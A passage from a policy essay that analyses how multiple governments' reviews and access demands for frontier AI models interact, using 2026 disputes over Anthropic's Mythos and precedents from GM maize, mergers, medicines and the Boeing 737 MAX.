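Foreign rivals are further behind. Amodei put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap matters for safety as well as sales. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities of closed models from six or seven months earlier. After nine months of reviews in sequence, anyone might be able to download a model about as good at cyberattacks as the one still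 waiting for approval. Parallel reviews lasting 5.5 months would usually end before that happened. The comparison is rough, partly because some developers train on the answers of released American models, so a late release could slow them too.

### Releasing country by country

A developer can avoid much of the delay by launching in each country as soon as that country approves, and a refusal then closes only that country's market. In the example, the first market opens after one month on average, the second after 2.5 and the third after 5.5, so the average wait is three months.

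| | Launch everywhere at once | Launch country by country |
|---|---|---|
| First customers, if all approve | 5.5 months | 1 month |
| Average wait per market, if all approve | 5.5 months | 3 months |
| Markets served on average, with independent decisions | 2.2 of 3 | 2.7 of 3 |

The slowest authority then delays release only for its own residents. This disadvantages small countries, because the developer has little reason to hurry its paperwork there, but no single regulator controls the worldwide release date.

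A developer can't publish open weights one country at a time. If it publishes as soon as one of the three authorities approves, the average wait is one month, and the chance of at least one approval is 99.9%. If it waits for all three, the average wait is 5.5 months, and the chance that all of them approve is 73%. The developer chooses whether to wait for the fastest authority or the slowest, unless its home government makes it wait.

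A staggered launch of a model that is good at cyberattacks also lets customers in the first country look for weaknesses in systems elsewhere while defenders in the other countries are still waiting for access. Governments therefore care about their place in the launch order as well as the final decision.

Training can't be staggered either. If the home government, the host of the data centre and the chip supplier each had to approve a run, the developer would need all three approvals before starting. At the earlier rental price, 29,000 idle chips would cost about $1.4 million a day, or $230 million over 5.5 months, which is more than the $140 million run itself. The developer would use the chips for other work in the meantime, but it would still have to plan around an unpredictable start date. Amodei now proposes that regulators should be able to block training and internal use as well as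 release. If several countries adopted his proposal separately, the delay before training would affect customers in every market.

### From extra work to a real contradiction

Some demands that seem to conflict can be met in the right order. If Washington wants to test a model before any foreign government sees it, and London wants to test it before release, the developer can satisfy both by delaying the release until Washington and then London have tested it. But the other reviews can't start until the American one finishes. With three authorities, this raises the average wait from 5.5 months to 7.5 months (3 for the American review, then 4.5 for the other two to finish in parallel).

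| Two demands on one developer | Can it meet both? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework; publish a similar one elsewhere | Yes, often with one text |
| Let government A test first; let government B test before release | Yes, if the release waits |
| Let government A test first; let government B test first | No, though the two may accept testing together |
| Keep foreigners from the model; give foreign officials access | Only with an exemption |
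| Train on certain data; train without those data | Only with two training runs |

The conflict over foreign access is the most important in practice. A home government may limit access to a model because it fears foreign attacks, while a foreign regulator wants access because it fears the same attacks. Each has good reasons, and the developer has no technical way to satisfy both.

### European and British access to Mythos

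In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and another 40 organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported a significant leap in capabilities, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Politico asked officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies about their contacts with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reported.

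In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to another cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said a similar offer would be "an ideal outcome" for the Anthropic talks. He avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for Mythos.

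Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access, which the June suspension complicated. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). BDM counts five months of negotiations, while Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, counts three months from when Mythos 5 was released to selected partners.

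By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and Regnier said ENISA would not get it. AISI didn't get it either, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### The American request and its reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026). An unnamed senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

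Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. But the White House has not published the request, so its wording and legal basis are unknown. Most accounts call it a request, but enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's article, says the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the administration's displeasure. This is another case of de facto approval, but here the company waits for Washington's permission to show a model to another government.

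It is less certain that the request explains why AISI missed Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced the US-only release, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. This is good evidence that the government was involved in the decision, but Anthropic has not said whether officials told it to leave AISI out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American officials had finished with Astra by then or the policy did not apply to every new model.

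Washington soon reversed the restriction on Britain, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, cites that report and adds that spokespeople for Trump and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. AISI seems to have kept that access, since Help Net Security lists it among the outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

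ENISA is not on that list, and there is no public sign that it has received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2. The unpublished American review framework might explain why. In mid-October Conner described it as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other foreign governments.

### Whether American and European law collided

American restrictions and the EU's evaluation powers could have contradicted each other in 2026, but there is no public record that they did. The Commission could not enforce its powers over frontier models until August, after the United States had lifted its June controls. ENISA then got Mythos 5 through negotiation, with no known order under the AI Act.

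The Act may also have given the Commission no authority over the first Mythos model. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. But EU guidelines treat even internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

The Commission's claim to later versions looks stronger. If Anthropic sells Fable in Europe, the Commission can plausibly argue that its power to evaluate the model covers the weights Fable shares with Mythos. Evaluators can have the same access as Anthropic's employees, so testing Fable without its safeguards would show European officials much of what Washington restricted in Mythos.

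If the Commission demanded this while an American order like the June one was in force, Anthropic would have good reason to obey the American order. In the earlier example, a developer earns 20 of its 100 in the strict market. Disobeying the Commission could cost it that 20 and a fine of 3, while disobeying its home government could lead to criminal penalties and put the whole 100 at risk.

There are less drastic solutions. The US government could exempt a regulator, as it did for a list of organisations in late June. The Commission could appoint American experts to do the evaluation, since the June directive restricted only foreign nationals. Those experts might still need permission to report technical details to the Commission. The Commission could also work from documents. According to Uuk, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the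 EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The companies can probably answer without giving anyone access to a model. But the advocacy groups behind November's open letter point out that this leaves the EU relying on developers' own declarations for its most demanding rules, so they want it to verify the companies' claims.

### Waiting for another government's tests

Several authorities with an interest in one model may not all review it. Testing is expensive, and a regulator can save money if another publishes its results. European agencies could learn something about Mythos Preview from AISI's assessment without having access to the model themselves.

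Suppose a test costs 6 and the results are worth 10 to each of two authorities, whichever of them does the work. An authority that tests gains 4. One that waits gains 10 if the other tests and nothing if it doesn't. If they can't coordinate and both reason in the same way, the stable outcome is for each to test with probability 0.4, because waiting then also gains 4 on average. The chance that neither tests is

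0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Each government would have been willing to pay for the test on its own, yet more than a third of the time neither runs it. The simplest remedy is to agree to take turns and share the results. That becomes harder when a home government insists on going first and classifies what it finds.

### Going first

Governments also have reasons to hurry. The first government to test a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems before others know about the weaknesses. Only one government can have this advantage. The American official's explanation in September was entirely about this kind of security.

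An early tester can also influence how later ones test. Developers that have prepared for one authority's tests would rather repeat them than prepare for new ones, and governments with few experts may copy a method that already works. AISI is well placed to benefit, with more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. During a visit to the United Nations in September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a leading role for the institute and a "single set of global principles and standards".

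EU ministers have similar ambitions. At a meeting on 1 December, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe must play an important role in creating a framework, and several colleagues called for an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had proposed requiring independent evaluators inside frontier developers. If the EU adopted such a rule for American companies and sent European evaluators, it would need Washington's cooperation whenever an order barred foreigners from a model.

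A regulator that waits can see which tests predicted real problems. But waiting is less attractive because the leading model changes every seven weeks, so evidence about one model may arrive when customers are already using the next.

### Bargaining over access

There is no clear public case of a government refusing a frontier model in order to win something unrelated. The bargaining so far has been over access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan lobbied for the American reversal. He credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Because Washington can withdraw its permission at any time, it has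 leverage in later negotiations with London, even if no one mentions it.

Britain regained access in less than three weeks, without a law on frontier AI. The EU has a larger market and can impose large fines, but it waited months for an older version. The Decoder attributed Europe's lack of access in the spring to its having no testing body with AISI's technical skill. Britain's close security relationship with the United States may matter as much. Opening a model to AISI, which can't fine the developer, is also less risky than giving evidence to European authorities, which can.

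The open letter urges the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The threat should work well when a company is merely reluctant to cooperate. But if Washington has forbidden the access, a fine punishes the company for a decision it didn't make. The pressure can then work only if it leads the company to lobby its own government for an exemption, and Washington cares enough about the company's European sales to grant one.

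## What crops, mergers, medicines and aircraft show

Disputes between governments over frontier models are recent, and most have lasted only weeks or months. Seed companies, merging companies, drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have needed approval from several governments for decades. In some of their disputes, one refusal changed the outcome everywhere, while in others it affected only one country. The best-known cases drew attention because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how conflicts end than of how often they occur.

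### A maize seed that China had not approved

A company that sells genetically modified seed needs permission from the country where farmers will plant it and from each country that will import the harvest as food or animal feed. These approvals can come years apart, so American farmers may lawfully grow a crop that China does not let in.

In 2010, the Swiss company Syngenta began selling American farmers Agrisure Viptera, an insect-resistant maize with a genetic trait called MIR162. Several federal agencies have to clear such a seed. According to Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation*, Syngenta told them that the trait would not affect American maize exports. The company said it had applied for approval in export markets and would teach growers to keep the maize away from countries that had not yet approved it.

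That promise was hard to keep because farmers deliver maize to storage sites where it mixes with their neighbours' crops, and it mixes again on trains and ships. China had a zero-tolerance policy, so a small amount of Viptera could get a whole cargo rejected.

For a while China accepted the grain anyway. It began rejecting cargoes in November 2013, and The Western Producer's *Syngenta expects no word on China GMO corn decision until summer* reported that the variety had by then been waiting four years for Chinese approval. Syngenta refused a request from two American grain trade groups to stop selling Viptera and a newer variety, Duracade, until the major importers approved them.

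By late April 2014 China had rejected nearly 1.45 million tonnes of American maize. The National Grain and Feed Association estimated that this cost grain companies $427 million in lost sales and rerouted ships (The Western Producer, *China’s corn rejections cost companies $427 million, says industry group*, 2014). American exports of maize and related products to China had fallen by 85% from a year earlier.

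The association put the damage to the whole industry much higher, at up to $2.9 billion. Most of that came from an estimated drop of 11 cents a bushel in the price farmers received, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Report discusses corn trade disruptions*. So farmers who had never planted Viptera lost money too. World Grain reported that the association forecast up to $3.4 billion of further losses in the 2014–15 season because Syngenta was launching Duracade, but China approved imports of Viptera before the end of 2014.

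These estimates come from a trade group whose members had lost money, and the effect of China's rejections is hard to separate from other influences on maize prices. Experts for the farmers who later sued Syngenta put the damage at about $5 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Syngenta answered that American regulators had fully approved both varieties before launch.

In June 2017 a federal jury in Kansas awarded nearly $218 million to about 7,300 growers, or roughly $30,000 each. Syngenta agreed to a wider settlement that September, and a judge approved it in December 2018 at $1.51 billion (Aiken, 2019, *Syngenta Settlement Approved by Federal Judge*). The *Final Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2018) covered about 652,000 farmers, grain handlers and ethanol plants, including growers who had never bought the seed. Syngenta did not admit liability.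 The average payment works out at about $2,300 before lawyers' fees.

China neither had nor claimed authority over Syngenta's American sales, but it prevailed in this case because nobody could keep the approved and unapproved grain apart at a reasonable cost. American courts then made Syngenta pay for some of the damage its early launch had caused others. Without the lawsuits, Syngenta would have kept the revenue from the seed while others bore most of the cost of the lost market.

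Seed companies have since been more careful about the order of approvals. Dow had American clearance for its Enlist maize in 2014 but delayed the full launch until China approved imports in 2017. Before the Viptera rejections, trade groups were already asking companies to wait for such approvals, so the settlement probably strengthened an existing norm. The slowest large importer can therefore set the launch date for American farmers.

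### Two mergers that one authority stopped

Companies that want to merge usually have to deal with the competition authority in every jurisdiction where they have substantial sales, wherever their headquarters are. In the EU, they cannot complete the merger until it is cleared. According to the European Commission's *Mergers* (2023), the vast majority of mergers notified to the Commission pass a routine review, which generally lasts up to 25 working days.

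General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell in October 2000, and the companies notified the European Commission on 5 February 2001. Both were American, but the EU had jurisdiction because their combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion and each had more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, according to the Commission's *Case No COMP/M.2220* (2001).

American officials acted first, accepting the $42 billion merger on 2 May on two conditions. The companies had to sell Honeywell's helicopter engine business, which had about $200 million in revenue, and license a new firm to service some of Honeywell's other engines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell* (2001) shows that the officials' main worry was the price of engines for American military helicopters.

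The Commission was more concerned about civil aviation. GE and Honeywell were the only makers of engines for large regional jets, so the merged company would have been the sole supplier. According to Warwick, the Commission reportedly first asked for the sale of businesses worth $6 billion, including most of Honeywell's avionics (aircraft electronics). GE offered a smaller package, and on 3 July the Commission prohibited the merger.

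The GE-Honeywell deal was the first US-approved merger that the EU blocked, according to Security Sales & Integration's *European Union Blocks $43 Billion GE-Honeywell Deal* (2001). General Electric (2001) complained that Canada and nearly a dozen other jurisdictions had also approved the deal with few if any conditions. Charles James, head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, objected that antitrust law should protect "competition, not competitors". He argued in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James* (2001) that customers would have gained from better products at lower prices.

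The companies gave up the merger despite those approvals. An EU court upheld the prohibition in 2005, although *Europees Hof bevestigt verbod op fusie tussen General Electric en Honeywell* notes that the court disagreed with some of the Commission's reasoning. A win for GE would have come four years too late to revive the deal.

Microsoft's purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard began similarly but ended differently. Microsoft agreed in January 2022 to pay $68.7 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued that December to stop the deal, while Japan, China, South Korea, Brazil and others cleared it, according to *EU*, a comparison of the European and British decisions by the law firm Bird & Bird.

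In April 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision because it was worried about cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a distant server and the player receives only the picture. The CMA's *Microsoft / Activision deal prevented to protect innovation and choice in cloud gaming* (2023) estimated that Microsoft already had 60–70% of that market worldwide. The CMA expected Microsoft to keep Activision's games, such as Call of Duty, for its own service.

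The European Commission had the same concern but cleared the deal three weeks later. Microsoft had promised free ten-year licences so that players in the European Economic Area (EEA) could stream Activision's games on any service. The CMA had rejected a similar promise because it would have had to police Microsoft's behaviour for ten years in a fast-changing market.

The FTC shared the concern, but it had to persuade a court, and it failed in July. Proskauer noted that Britain's was by then the only authority still preventing the deal. Three authorities had seen the same problem, and the outcome depended on which of them could block the deal without going to court and was unwilling to accept a promise.

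Microsoft considered buying Activision despite the CMA's block. Hirst, Crofts and colleagues (2023) reported in *Microsoft is exploring options to close Activision deal despite UK block* that one option was for Activision to leave the UK. Britain accounted for just over £700 million of Activision's £6.3 billion turnover, or about 11%, and a company could give up that much for a deal of this size. But Microsoft also sells Windows and cloud computing in Britain, and could hardly take those out of the CMA's reach. The CMA's leverage came from Microsoft's whole British business, which was much larger than the part affected by the merger.

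Delay was also becoming expensive. In July the two companies extended their deadline, and Microsoft agreed that the fee it would owe Activision if the deal collapsed would rise from $3 billion to $3.5 billion after 29 August and to $4.5 billion after 15 September, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

On 22 August the CMA formally prohibited the original deal worldwide, and Microsoft submitted a new one. Under the new deal, described in the CMA's *Microsoft submits new deal for review* (2023), the French publisher Ubisoft would buy the cloud streaming rights outside the EEA to Activision's existing games and to those Activision released over the next 15 years. The CMA cleared this version on 13 October, 170 days after its first refusal. In the CMA's *Microsoft concession a gamechanger that will promote competition*, chief executive Sarah Cardell said the CMA was the only competition agency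 in the world to have achieved this outcome.

The British objection therefore changed who holds the streaming rights in Brazil and Japan, where the authorities had approved the original deal. Music Business Worldwide's *EU approves Microsoft’s $69bn takeover of Activision Blizzard* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the company would apply the EU's licences globally. This voluntary extension did not satisfy the British regulator, which wanted stricter terms.

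In both disputes the strictest authority prevailed because a merger is a single act. GE could not own Honeywell in America and leave it independent in Europe. The disputes ended differently because Microsoft could separate the part that worried Britain and was willing to sell it, whereas GE would have had to give up much of what it was buying.

### Medicines: separate decisions and long delays

A drug company applies separately for permission to sell a new medicine in the United States, the EU and Japan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for the United States. The European Commission decides for the EU on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, and Japan's health ministry relies on a specialist review agency. Each decision covers only sales in the regulator's own territory.

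Thalidomide is the classic example of how separate national decisions can limit harm. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957. An American company applied to the FDA in September 1960, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In November 1961 the German company withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because the FDA had not yet approved the drug, though some American women had received samples that the American company gave to doctors as part of its trials.

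The American refusal kept the drug off the American market despite German approval, but it did not protect patients in Germany. Each country's decision held within its borders because the product was a pill that someone had to make, pack and sell there. Kelsey's caution also shows that a regulator can benefit from waiting, since harm in countries that approved a product earlier may reveal what the tests missed.

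Delay also harms patients, who go without a useful medicine until it arrives. Researchers have measured this delay, known as "drug lag", for decades. In the 2000s, new medicines typically reached Japan years after the United States, while the gap between the United States and Europe was more often months.

Slow officials were only part of the reason. Companies often applied later in Japan, partly because Japanese regulators wanted trials on Japanese patients. Suppose a company applies in Japan 24 months after it applies in the United States, and the Japanese review takes 18 months instead of 12. The lag is then

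24 + 18 − 12 = 30 months.

Even if Japan's reviewers had matched the American speed, the lag would still have been 24 months, so closing it required both faster reviews and earlier applications. Japan set up a new review agency in 2004 and hired many more reviewers. Regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan had been working since 1990 on common guidelines for trials and applications, which made it easier to use foreign results and to include Japanese patients in international trials from the start. The lag became much shorter for medicines that companies submitted in Japan, although some small foreign firms still don't apply there.

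Reliance goes further than common guidelines. An agency bases its decision on another agency's review but stays responsible for that decision. Since January 2024 Britain has had a procedure for medicines already approved by certain trusted agencies, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others, and it can still refuse. A small agency can save a lot of work this way, but it risks repeating the first agency's mistakes.

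Mutual recognition has been slow to arrange even between partners with experienced regulators. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They never fully implemented that part of the agreement, and they phased in a revised version between 2017 and 2019, after each had spent years assessing the other's inspectors. These inspections check whether factories follow manufacturing rules, which is a much narrower judgment than whether a medicine is safe enough to sell.

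### Aircraft after the 737 MAX accidents

Aviation relies on foreign approvals more than the other three industries do. The authority in the manufacturer's home jurisdiction certifies a new aircraft design first. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Other authorities then issue their own approvals, but they normally accept most of the first authority's work and check only selected points. Without this arrangement, each manufacturer would have to repeat thousands of tests for every country where airlines fly its planes.

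The FAA and EASA both certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators found that a primary cause of both crashes was a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor failed. Many pilots did not know the software existed.

The investigations also damaged confidence in the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do part of its certification work. Foreign authorities had relied on that work, so one country's mistake put the aircraft into service around the world. The earlier calculation of shared errors showed this weakness of a common procedure.

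After the second MAX crash, foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA, its home authority, did. China acted on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Foreign regulators could act within hours because airlines need permission to use a country's airspace and an airliner is hard to hide.

They then decided separately when to let it fly again.

| Authority | When flights could resume | Time after the United States |
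|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | – |
| Brazil | Late November 2020 | About a week |
| Canada | January 2021 | About two months |
| EU and UK | 27 January 2021 | 70 days |
| China | Technical approval in December 2021; commercial flights from 13 January 2023 | About 26 months to the first flights |

EASA had decided early on to do its own assessment. EASA (2020) said about 20 of its experts worked on it for around 20 months, with Boeing, the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators. They began with MCAS and extended the review to the whole flight control system, including the wiring. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had worked fully independently of Boeing and the FAA, according to AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021).

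After this work, EASA required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA, so European and American airlines fly a MAX with the same software and equipment. The two authorities differed only over how crews should operate it. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column, and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot in certain high-precision landings.

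The two authorities worked on the changes together, and European questions may have affected what Boeing offered to both, so the identical hardware does not prove that EASA simply followed the FAA. Boeing also agreed with EASA to make the aircraft's systems more resistant to sensor failures in future. Boeing has good reason to build one version of the MAX, so a change it makes for Europe is likely to reach American passengers too.

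European authority also extended to some foreign airlines. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) was mandatory for foreign organisations that held an EASA certificate, so an airline from outside Europe had to meet equivalent conditions, including crew training, before it could fly a MAX in Europe.

China's much longer delay is harder to interpret. Its regulator accepted the technical changes about a year after the FAA did, and airlines took another 13 months to resume flights. Pilot training, pandemic restrictions on travel and poor relations with Washington may all have contributed.

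No regulator decided for the others, because each one, including the FAA, controlled only whether the MAX could fly in its own airspace. They reached nearly the same technical result because the aircraft was difficult to vary and they shared their evidence. The accidents weakened acceptance of American certification but did not end it, since EASA worked with the FAA throughout and did not design a separate test programme for every part of the plane.

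### Where the comparisons with AI fail

| Industry | Can companies divide the product by country? | Can they undo a release? | Home government's power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Hardly, because grain mixes in storage and shipping | Slowly, over later harvests | Can allow planting but cannot open foreign ports | China's rules disrupted American trade and changed later launches |
| Mergers | Not the merger itself, but sometimes particular assets or rights | Easily before completion, at great cost afterwards | Its approval cannot override a foreign veto | The strictest authority prevailed: the EU in 2001, the UK in 2023 |
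| Medicines | Yes | Companies can recall stock, but not the harm to patients | Decides for its own market; others may use its review | Each authority prevailed at home |
| Aircraft | Operating rules yes, the design hardly | Yes, by grounding | Certifies first, and others normally accept most of its work | Separate decisions on dates, nearly identical aircraft |

A model that runs on the developer's servers is most like a medicine, because the developer can sell or withdraw it country by country. By that analogy, each regulator should decide for its own market. But a pill taken in Germany has no effect on someone in Canada, whereas criminals can use a hosted model to attack targets abroad.

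Delays also matter more for AI. A medicine may stay useful for decades, so a country that approves it a year late still gets most of the benefit. EASA's 70-day delay after the FAA was short for an aircraft that airlines will fly for 20 years or more. An AI model typically leads for only seven weeks, so the same delay would last longer than its lead.

Open weights are as hard to separate by country as maize, but the most permissive country is likely to prevail, not the strictest. China's rules on MIR162 maize prevailed because China could test a ship's cargo and turn the ship away, and because exporters wanted to sell there. Weights don't pass through a port where a country could stop them. Copies of published weights also remain available, whereas a seed trait disappears from the harvest if farmers stop planting it.

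The crop comparison works better for businesses that build on an open model and want to sell in a strict market. They resemble the grain exporters, who had contracts to lose and pressed Syngenta to wait. If enough of a developer's commercial users faced a ban in Europe or China, they might persuade it to delay publishing the model. That pressure would have little effect on users who have nothing to sell there.

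A training run is the closest match to a merger, since it happens once for all markets. If several large markets required prior consent to training, as they do for mergers, the strictest regulator might well decide the outcome for all of them. Competition authorities have that power because governments passed laws that make companies selling in their markets wait for approval before merging. No government has passed such a law for training. A merger regulator can also examine two existing businesses and name the part it wants sold, as the CMA in effect did with the streaming rights, whereas a regulator would have nothing comparable to examine or remove before a training run.

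A refusal is also easier to enforce against a merger than against an AI model. Microsoft needed a public, lawful transfer of ownership, and the CMA could have taken it to court if it had completed the deal anyway. A developer that trained a model only for internal use would need nothing from a foreign regulator that objected.

Aviation offers the most useful precedent for sharing tests, but sharing there depends on conditions that AI lacks. Aircraft regulators have agreed technical standards, decades of experience with one another's work, and detailed information from manufacturers. EASA worked with Boeing for 20 months on the MAX, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent much of 2026 waiting for any access to Mythos. An aircraft also stays as tested unless someone modifies it, whereas a developer can alter a hosted model's safeguards overnight. A regulator relying on a foreign test would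 therefore need to know whether the test still applied to the version on sale.
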